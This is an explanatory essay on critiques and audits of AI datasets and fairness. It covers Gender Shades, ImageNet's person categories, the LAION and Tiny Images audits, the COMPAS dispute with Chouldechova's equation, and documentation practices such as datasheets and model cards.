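*Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio and Klein, brings these strands together in seven principles, including examining power, considering context and making labour visible. In one of its cases, from 2014, the news site FiveThirtyEight charted kidnappings in Nigeria using GDELT, a database of events compiled from news reports. GDELT could count several reports of one kidnapping as several kidnappings, so the chart partly measured media attention. Another case is counter-data in Dalton and Thatcher's sense. María Salguero, frustrated by poor official records, has mapped killings of women in Mexico using news reports and other sources. Her map also depends on what journalists notice, but she examines each case and records its details,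 so others can check and correct them.

### Can this kind of criticism be wrong?

Scientists often object that such work cannot be tested, because if every dataset is constructed, no observation could show that a particular one is not. This is a fair objection to the slogan that all data are capta, but it applies less to claims about the effect of a specific choice. Klein's claim that a search by full name misses Hemings could have turned out false, and so could the suspicion that 50 million search terms would produce chance matches. The other common objection is that critics are weak in statistics. In the flu case, boyd and Crawford's general warning was sound, but it took people with statistical training to measure the error and show how to reduce it.

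Humanities scholars have made the same complaint about each other. In 2019 the literary scholar Nan Da published "The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies" in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. She re-examined several prominent studies, tried to reproduce some of their results, and concluded that only the field's obvious findings were solid. She criticized Ted Underwood, among others, who had trained a classifier to tell detective stories from a random mix of other fiction. After training on older detective stories, it could still recognize newer ones, so Underwood concluded that the genre had been fairly stable. Da objected that he should have compared each period's detective stories with other fiction from the same period, because all fiction might have changed between periods.

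Underwood and other scholars Da had criticised replied that her own analyses contained technical mistakes and that a handful of papers could not discredit a whole field. Both sides were now arguing about control groups and replication, as scientists would in such a dispute. Klein, who took part in the journal's online forum on the article, argued that rigour should also include attention to power. Katherine Bode had raised a more basic problem two years before Da, when she criticised Moretti and his collaborator Matthew Jockers for not publishing the datasets behind their results. This left other scholars in much the same position as the outsiders who tried to reconstruct Google Flu Trends.

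## 2018–2024: Audits of datasets and benchmarks

From 2018, critics trained in computer science tested commercial programs and examined the contents of large image collections. Their audits produced figures that others could check, and several companies and universities changed or withdrew products within months.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Existing test collections had too few darker-skinned women to show much about how well the programs worked on them. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4 per cent.

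Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and typical skin colours in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the human range. Three people, including both authors, labelled each face as male or female, based on name, title and appearance. They also labelled skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist decided the final skin labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru concede that labelling people only as male or female leaves out transgender people, and that the scale distinguishes pale skins more finely than dark ones.

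The table gives each group's share of the portraits and the percentage of its faces that each program got wrong.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
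| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's overall error rate is the average of its rates for the four groups, weighted by group size: 0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3 per cent. Darker-skinned women are about a fifth of the people but contribute 4.4 of those 6.3 points, or about 70 per cent of the errors. With the mix of people in IJB-A, the overall rate would fall to 2.2 per cent, but the program would still misclassify about one darker-skinned woman in five.

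Even if the African parliaments published worse photographs, that would not explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which are of good quality and include both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's program classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly, but misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women. The test does not identify the cause. Skin colour itself may matter less than face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, and none of the companies described its training data.

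In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM's rate fell least, and its program still misjudged about one in six of these women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that were not in the first audit. Amazon's program got 31.37 per cent of the darker-skinned women wrong and Kairos's 22.50 per cent, which were similar to the original three companies' rates a year earlier. The comparison suggests that bad publicity had an effect, because general progress in the field would have helped Amazon too. However, the three companies knew by then which test to expect, so they may have improved less on other faces.

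Whether a program should guess people's gender from their faces at all remained an open question after accuracy improved. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its features that guessed gender, age and emotion.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The main evidence on it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests programs that companies submit. NIST published its first large study of group differences in December 2019. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*, NIST advised caution in drawing conclusions from research like Buolamwini's. Yet NIST found differences between groups in most of the programs.

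NIST distinguishes false negatives, where a program fails to match two pictures of the same person, from false positives, where it matches pictures of two different people. Someone whose phone does not recognise them can try again, but a false positive in a police search can lead to an arrest. In the 2019 study, many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. But NIST could not detect this gap in some highly accurate programs for searching large collections, so the gap is not inevitable.

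NIST still runs the test, and last updated the results in *FRTE Demographics* in March 2025. It sets each program's threshold so that the program wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall, and reports the best and worst rates among 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST says one reason may be that the training data included too few faces from a group.

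Face recognition has become far more accurate since 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) puts errors in good conditions at around one in 1,000, but reports that programs still do worse on women than on men and on Black people than on white people. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (May 2026) reported that gaps between groups were shrinking among the newest age-estimation programs.

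By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, most of them of Black people. The error gap explains only part of this. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a program matched him with a grainy picture of a man in a hood, and he spent 17 months in jail. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so even a program with equal error rates would have led its staff to accuse non-white customers more often. An audit of a program can measure how often it errs for each group, but not how many people those errors harm, because that also depends on where people install the program, which pictures they give it and what they do with a match.

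### ImageNet's categories for people

The three companies kept their training data secret, but ImageNet's creators published theirs in 2009. By November 2024 researchers had cited the original ImageNet paper more than 76,000 times, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which two of ImageNet's creators co-wrote, describes how ImageNet got its categories. Its creators took them from WordNet, a Princeton database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges these from general to specific. They entered each noun in several image search engines. Only about a tenth of the results from such engines were right, so they hired workers on Mechanical Turk to check the pictures. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a page of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. Pictures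 that enough workers had clicked went into the dataset, which grew to 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

This works well for "Burmese cat". But 2,832 of the categories were for people, and they included "debtor", "failure", "kleptomaniac" and a number of slurs. The creators had removed the nouns that WordNet marked as offensive but missed others. A search engine returns pictures for almost any noun, and workers tend to answer yes when asked whether a thing is in a picture. The category "failure" could therefore fill up with faces even if nobody believed that a face can show failure. Few researchers saw these categories, because most used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, which included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

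Kate Crawford, co-author of the six provocations about big data, and the artist Trevor Paglen made the rest widely known in September 2019 with *Excavating AI*. They describe a photograph of a child in sunglasses that ImageNet classified as a "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". They also trained a program only on the categories for people and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload photographs of themselves and see the labels it assigned. The experiment showed what a program learns from such labels, but not that any product in use had learned them. Crawford and Paglen say that people typically used ImageNet to recognise objects.

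They argue more broadly that no technical repair will be enough. Even if somebody deletes the insults and balances the skin tones, the dataset will still assume that a concept such as gender has a fixed meaning and that a picture reveals it. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face.

The ImageNet team had taken its pictures of people offline in January 2019 and announced a repair in the month the essay appeared. Twelve graduate students reviewed the 2,832 categories of people and flagged 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Online workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 by how easily each brought an image to mind. Only 158 scored 4 or more. "Skier" scored 4.50 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The team later deleted 2,702 of the categories.

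The team thus accepted much of Crawford and Paglen's argument, agreeing that most nouns for people do not belong in an image dataset, but not that all such labelling is wrong. It gave the example of a program that identifies swimmers for safety monitoring, and said that each use needs its own ethical assessment. That seems reasonable for "swimmer", where the evidence is in the picture, but less convincing for some of the other categories that passed the test. Yang and colleagues report that "daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other woman or girl. They suggest that workers may have thought of their own daughters.

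The Art Newspaper (2019) quoted Crawford and Paglen as welcoming a "first step" but doubting that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined the updated dataset and called its remaining flaw "automated essentialism". Deleting categories also doesn't protect the privacy of people who appear in pictures of something else. Yang, Yau and colleagues, in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found faces in 243,198 of the competition's pictures, or 17 per cent, and blurred them. Programs trained on the blurred pictures were at most about one percentage point less accurate.

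### The critics' own use of photographs

Crawford and Paglen also showed training pictures in an art exhibition in Milan. More than a hundred came from JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Michael Lyons and two colleagues had made in 1996. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, objects that the women had agreed to scientific use but nobody had asked them about an exhibition. Visitors' and photographers' pictures of the display spread online, and Getty Images sold one clear photograph of a woman's face until Lyons persuaded the agency to remove it. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised themselves in the exhibition could ask to have their picture taken down. Lyons answers that consent has to come first. His answer is hard to dispute, especially since Crawford and Paglen's essay condemns ImageNet's creators for using people's photographs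 without their knowledge.

Lyons also disputes the essay's facts. Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE to explain what a training set is. They wrote that it was meant to help machines recognise emotions and that it assumed a fixed relationship between a person's face and feelings. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons says he made the dataset to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. Sixty Japanese women rated the pictures on six emotion words, and a file distributed with them warns that an expression is always a mixture. In a later study with JAFFE, 82 per cent of Japanese participants but only 34 per cent of Americans saw anger in one of the angry poses.

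Lyons is defending his own work. But the journal *AI & Society*, which had republished the essay, printed a correction by Crawford and Paglen (2021). According to the correction, the editor had removed a figure over copyright and consent concerns, and had also removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose. Their criticism does fit some of JAFFE's later users. Lyons reports that computer scientists made it a common benchmark for programs that classify expressions, and that he warned them in 2007 that classifying expressions was not the same as recognising emotions. The case against ImageNet's categories does not depend on JAFFE.

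### Tiny Images and LAION

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) list six large collections, including ImageNet, in which none of the people pictured had given consent. One of these was 80 Million Tiny Images. According to Biometric Update, its makers at MIT had entered more than 53,000 WordNet nouns in search engines. Unlike ImageNet's creators, they relied on an automated procedure, and the categories included racist and misogynistic slurs used to label pictures of people. Researchers had used the collection for over a decade before anyone audited it.

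MIT withdrew the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in the summer of 2020, after journalists reported on Prabhu and Birhane's draft. Its makers said in a statement, reprinted by The Next Web (2020), that the pictures were so numerous and so small, at 32 by 32 pixels, that even inspecting them by hand could not guarantee finding everything offensive. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes that a few bad items can cancel the advantage of having so much data. This is right about responsibility, because nobody could vouch for the contents, but it overstates the effect on accuracy, since a few bad pictures in 80 million hardly affect what a program learns.

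The makers also asked people to delete their copies but could not enforce the request. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets drawn from the collection, stayed in use. Crawford and Paglen had warned a year earlier that withdrawing a dataset does not affect the programs already trained on it and makes it harder to find the source of their faults.

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with the text that accompanied the picture. LAION went further than MIT and used neither a list of nouns nor human labellers. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on part of the dataset. Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had found pornography and racist text in a smaller predecessor in 2021. To test whether collecting more data dilutes such material, Birhane and others later ran a hate-speech classifier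 over text from collections of 400 million and 2 billion pictures. Hateful text was nearly 12 per cent more frequent in the larger collection. This result depends on a classifier that was itself trained on human labels, with the problems such labels bring.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 3,226 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Viewing the images would have been illegal, so Thiel took entries that LAION's own software rated as probably unsafe and used a Microsoft service to compare them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations helped verify the results, and 1,008 had outside confirmation. The 3,226 links are about one in 1.8 million entries, so a researcher who drew 10,000 entries at random would almost certainly have found none. The count is a minimum, because fingerprints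 match only images that an agency already has on file, and many of the links no longer worked.

LAION took the dataset offline. With help from child-protection organisations, it identified and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008, and published the cleaned version in August 2024. Models trained on the original remained in circulation.

Thiel's audit found abuse images in the dataset, and copying them is itself a harm to the children pictured. But the audit did not show that these images are why image generators can produce abuse material. As Thiel acknowledged, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Separating the causes would require comparing models trained with and without the abuse images.

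In 2024 Birhane and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison for racial bias, using pairs of models with the same design, one trained on the 400 million pictures and the other on the 2 billion. Among the large models, the one trained on more data was 65 per cent more likely to label a Black man a criminal, but among the small models it was 20 per cent less likely, a difference no one would have predicted from inspecting the two datasets.

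### Who makes the datasets

Audits of single datasets don't show whether the faults they find are typical. In 2021 Emily Denton and four colleagues published a "genealogy" of ImageNet, Foucault's term for a history of how something came to seem natural. They analysed major texts about ImageNet's creation and influence, and concluded that its creators treated more data as a good in itself, expected computation to settle what a picture means, and kept the labellers' work out of sight. This explains how a label like "kleptomaniac" could get into the dataset without anybody defending it. But their account is an interpretation of a single, unusual dataset.

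Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Denton and Alex Hanna took a larger sample for "Do Datasets Have Politics?" (2021), whose title plays on Winner's essay. They collected about 500 computer vision datasets and analysed the publications that introduced 114 of them. They found that dataset makers valued efficiency over care, universal coverage over attention to context, and building models over work on data. A short conference paper may leave out care that its authors took, which is one argument for the standard documentation other researchers were proposing in those years.

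Bernard Koch, Denton, Hanna and Jacob Foster counted how often researchers used each dataset, based on records from the website Papers With Code. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on the same few datasets. Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of some 43,000 recorded uses. This is the firmest result of the three. A mistake at one of these institutions can therefore spread through a whole field. Researchers also have a good reason to use the same datasets, since two laboratories can compare their programs only if they use the same test.

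### What a general benchmark measures

Also in 2021, Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues questioned what such shared tests can show. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything and finds that the door marked "everything else" leads outside. They argue that researchers treated ImageNet as a test of vision in general and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, as a test of language understanding, although no finite set of tasks can represent such a broad ability. They also argue that the makers chose these tasks partly for convenience. Well over a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 competition categories are dog breeds. Their objection is about construct validity, and they recommend testing narrower, definable abilities.

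They ran no experiments, and other people's experiments partly favour ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but their ranking hardly changed. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt assembled a deliberately different dataset of the same size, with other categories and much less careful labels. Well-known model architectures trained on it from scratch ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

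ImageNet was therefore a good test of which of two designs learns better, and engineers mostly used it for that. Raji and her colleagues were criticizing the stronger claim that a program with a high score can see as well as a person, which the experiments do not support. Critics and engineers have since had much the same argument about language models.

### Audits since 2025

Recent audits have found some of the old problems in newer datasets. In 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues examined CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. Its makers had used software to blur the faces. In a sample of 0.1 per cent of the dataset, Hong's group found thousands of identity documents, such as passports and driving licences, and more than 800 job applications from people they could confirm were real. From the faces the software had missed in the sample, they estimated that the full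 dataset contained about 102 million unblurred faces.

In October 2025, almost two years after the LAION case received worldwide publicity, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that NudeNet contained over 120 images of known victims of child abuse. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited it.

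In a paper presented in 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues surveyed nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets from 1990 to 2024. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80 per cent of the material in the most widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. The number of languages and countries represented had grown, but their relative representation had not improved much since 2013.

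All of these datasets were released publicly. Prabhu and Birhane complained in 2020 that outsiders knew almost nothing about JFT-300M, Google's private collection of more than 300 million pictures, and the companies behind today's leading models do not release their training data either. The most open organisations therefore face most of the public audits, and LAION might have escaped criticism if it had not published its links.

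Sony's researchers have shown that a dataset of people's pictures can be built with their consent, at least for testing. In November 2025 they published 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who were paid and can withdraw their pictures. CommonPool is more than a million times larger, so Sony's dataset can't replace the collections companies use to train their models. But it let the researchers investigate why accuracy differs between groups, a question *Gender Shades* had left open. Some programs were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and the researchers traced part of the difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles.

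## 2016–2022: How the criticism entered responsible AI

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts in several American states use such ratings when they decide on bail or sentences. ProPublica compared the ratings of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a medium or high rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about six in ten of the defendants in each group who received one were arrested again.

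Both claims were correct. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists spent years working out the implications, and in the process many of the critics' questions became part of responsible AI.

### Why both sides were right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the puzzle in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) with an equation that connects four quantities. If a program rates everyone as either high or low risk, then for any group of defendants:

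- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who have a new arrest.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out right.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the program had rated low risk.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people with no new arrest whom the program had rated high risk.

The correct high-risk ratings make up a share p · (1−FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. All the wrong ones fall on people with no new arrest, who are a share 1−p of the group, so dividing by 1−p gives the false positive rate:

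FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

A program might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have a new arrest, and the program rates 350 of them high risk. Those 350 are 60 per cent of its high-risk ratings, so it also rates 233 of the 500 people with no new arrest high risk, a false positive rate of 0.47. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people have a new arrest, and the program rates 210 of them high risk. It also rates 140 of the 700 people with no new arrest high risk, a false positive rate of 0.20.

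Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 0.20 with the same PPV, the program would have to miss 70 per cent of the people in that group who are arrested again. If the program had the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, a high-risk rating would be right 78 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the high-risk ratings are never wrong. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

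Fairness researchers mostly concluded that people have to choose a fairness criterion by its consequences. Chouldechova then examined how unequal error rates would affect defendants if judges set sentences by the score. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in 2018 that false positive rates will usually differ when the groups' risks differ, so a gap does not by itself show that a program is unfair. They also argued that forcing the rates to be equal can harm the people it is meant to protect.

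Critics drew a different lesson. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, say that the two sides were really arguing about values, and that making the argument mathematical made it harder for defendants to take part. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) objects more generally that formal definitions turn fairness into something that can be verified in a system, and hide the conditions that produced the unequal figures. It reports that some humanities scholars would rather not build certain systems at all. The critics and the researchers who formalize fairness disagree less than they seem to, because the equation supports the critics' view that no neutral criterion exists. But it took mathematics to show that choosing between criteria is unavoidable.

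### Arrests are not crimes

The equation takes the base rates as given. Jacobs and Wallach ask what the rates measure, using ideas from political science, education and psychology. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a person's risk of committing another crime. Operationalisation is the step from the construct to something measurable. COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", so the program predicts arrests.

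Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 400 of the offenders there, but only 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are then 0.4 and 0.2, although people in both places offend at the same rate. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would rate twice as many people high risk in the first neighbourhood, and a test against the arrest records would find no mistakes.

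Jacobs and Wallach propose checking such measures for reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and one experienced New York teacher, Tim Clifford, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

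Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and the table applies each to a recidivism score. They discuss face, content, convergent and consequential validity for COMPAS; the other three entries are illustrations.

| Validity | Question | Recidivism score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Probably, since COMPAS draws on several theories of crime |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No: arrests miss undetected crimes and include mistaken arrests |
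| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Agreement with other scores that count arrests would prove little |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else as well? | It may partly measure how closely police watch a neighbourhood |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | A tester could compare it with crimes that people admit to in confidential surveys |
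| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Scores should fall with age, as offending does |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Courts may detain more Black defendants who would not have reoffended |

They conclude that a score that counts arrests as crimes can only make racist policing worse. That is too strong. Judges without a score also read arrest records, so the score's effect depends on how they would have decided without it. The scheme was still in use in 2025, when *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applied it to language models that grade other models' answers.

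### Five traps

Jacobs and Wallach presented their paper at FAccT, the responsible AI community's conference. The conference grew out of workshops that began in 2014. It first met in New York in February 2018, and *Gender Shades* was among the papers presented. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) count 942 FAccT papers up to July 2025 in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

STS reached the conference early. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, name Suchman, Collins, Agre and Forsythe as forerunners who had criticised the AI of their day on similar grounds. Computer scientists learn to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues think this habit fails for fairness, which belongs to a court or an employer and not to the software they use. They describe five traps:

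- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A risk program may come with a guarantee that it treats racial groups alike, but judges follow its advice only some of the time. If they overrule it more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds.
- The portability trap is moving a solution to a place where its assumptions fail. French engineers once designed generators and light bulbs that did not work out in West Africa, because nobody had considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Code for choosing job applicants fairly may fail in the same way in a bail hearing.
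- The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole concept. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80 per cent of another's rate, and programmers have made this a definition of unfairness. In law it is only the first step. The employer can then show that the selection test relates to the job, and the applicant can point to an equally effective test that discriminates less.
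- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people respond to a new tool. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, and defendants who guess its purpose may lie. Judges who see a number for dangerousness may also think less about rehabilitation.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be a piece of technology. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release most defendants facing non-violent charges, and would not need to score them.

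Selbst and colleagues cite Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which supports their point about judges. In 2011, the state began requiring judges to consider risk scores. Bail decisions changed at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. A designer who looked only at the software would have missed this.

Selbst and colleagues warn against leaving things out of a model, but they accept that nobody can model a whole society. They advise designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's decision, alongside the technical ones. This modest rule does not tell a designer which element matters most.

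### Datasheets and model cards

Other researchers turned the criticism into forms for engineers to fill in. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups. As a specimen, they answered them for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for testing face recognition. In brief:

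- Motivation: to study face recognition in pictures taken under uncontrolled conditions.
- Composition: 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, of whom 77.5 per cent are male and 83.5 per cent white.
- Collection: software gathered the pictures from online news. Nobody asked the people for consent, and it is unknown whether an ethics board reviewed the work.
- Processing: software found the faces, and the names came from the captions.
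- Uses: not suitable for high-stakes purposes such as law enforcement.
- Distribution: public download since October 2007.
- Maintenance: the University of Massachusetts hosts the collection and lists known errors.

Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, because an awkward answer may change the plan. They oppose filling in the form automatically for the same reason. An earlier version had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, but product teams at technology companies tended to avoid answering it, so the group moved those questions into the other sections.

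The sample datasheet also shows that a form can prompt someone to consider a question without ensuring a good answer. It describes the risk of harm to the people pictured as minimal because the pictures were already public. boyd and Crawford had rejected this reasoning in their 2012 provocations, and Crawford also co-authored the datasheet proposal.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document of one or two pages for trained models. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The results should give error rates for each group and for combinations of groups. A 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why combinations matter. The judges found no discrimination against Black women because the company hired both women and Black people,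 but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories.

One of their sample cards describes Perspective, a Google program that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or unreasonableness that could "make you leave a discussion". The card recommends using the program to help human moderators and advises against fully automatic moderation. It also reports that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth did much better. The card describes the training data only in general terms because the data are proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

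Many people fill in only part of the forms. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the proposal for model cards and the cards that developers publish. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most had something about training, but the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were the least often complete. Users most need the last two to decide whether a model suits their purpose. The study also found that better cards moderately increased downloads. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou found a similar pattern for datasets in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had complete documentation, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads.

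*AI Data Development* (2025) proposes scoring the quality of the answers as well, with 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already cover some of what security specialists need and would add only a few questions. The companies with the most widely used models have not become more open. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic score of their disclosures, gave them an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some questions and added companies, but training data remained among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

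### A loan from the archives

A datasheet describes a dataset that someone has already decided to collect. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) want to change how people make that decision by borrowing from archivists, who have collected records of human life for far longer than computer scientists have.

An archive begins with a mission statement about what it will collect. Several people then judge whether material fits the mission and record their reasons. An archivist who breaks a professional code of ethics can lose membership of the profession's association. Small archives share costs through consortia, and some communities run their own archives. Mukurtu, a system for indigenous communities, lets them label their own pictures and decide who may see them. AI researchers typically start with whatever is available on the internet rather than with a mission statement.

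Jo and Gebru try out the idea on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It was trained on 8 million documents linked from Reddit posts that had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. American Reddit users were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru write a mission statement that describes the collection as material for research, not for commercial products. They also write one for a second collection, of spoken American English from people who rarely write online. Collectors could build it by searching community archives, recording oral histories and sending recording kits to rural areas.

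Klein and colleagues say that the paper has become even more important as the training data of language models have become a public concern. But its methods are expensive, and Jo and Gebru acknowledge that nobody has shown how to apply them at the scale of AI datasets. A committee cannot appraise 8 million documents one by one, and newer models train on far more. Archivists can also choose badly. Until the 1960s, as Jo and Gebru point out, archives mostly kept the papers of governments and elites, which is partly why James Hemings is so hard to find in Jefferson's. The proposal is more practical for small collections, such as those used to test a model on a particular group of speakers.

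### FAccT examines itself

In 2022 two groups reviewed the first years of the FAccT conference. Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, in "Four Years of FAccT", classified its papers by topic, method and discipline, analysed who cited whom, and surveyed members of the community. They wanted to know what kept the research from benefiting society more widely, and they collected members' suggestions for change.

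Abeba Birhane and colleagues were more critical in "The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics". They read papers from FAccT and a related conference, AIES, and noted whether each dealt with a concrete use or people's experience, and whether it named the groups at risk. They found that most papers had commendable aims but paid only shallow attention to the harm AI does to marginalised groups. This is a judgement about what a paper ought to contain. Chouldechova's equation about error rates, for example, is useful to all of these groups even though it names none. The criticism is fairer when applied to papers that claim to help particular people but say little about them.

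Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 3,536 papers from the two conferences and from AI safety, and found that 95.4 per cent did not seriously engage with the other field. They used a language model to classify the papers, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### Too vague to build with?

The work on measurement best answers the engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less than equally sick white patients, so only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black. Obermeyer's group calculated that selecting equally sick patients at the same rate would raise the share to 46.5 per cent. Engineers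 can act on this finding by making the program predict illness instead of cost.

Selbst and colleagues also turn their traps into a checklist, in reverse order. A designer asks whether a tool is appropriate at all, whether it will change the situation it is meant for, whether it can handle the full meaning of fairness, whether it fits the local context, and whether the model includes the people who matter. For example, they say that if fairness requires that defendants be able to dispute a score, the designer should build a model that people can understand, and the court should give defence lawyers a formal chance to challenge errors in the data.

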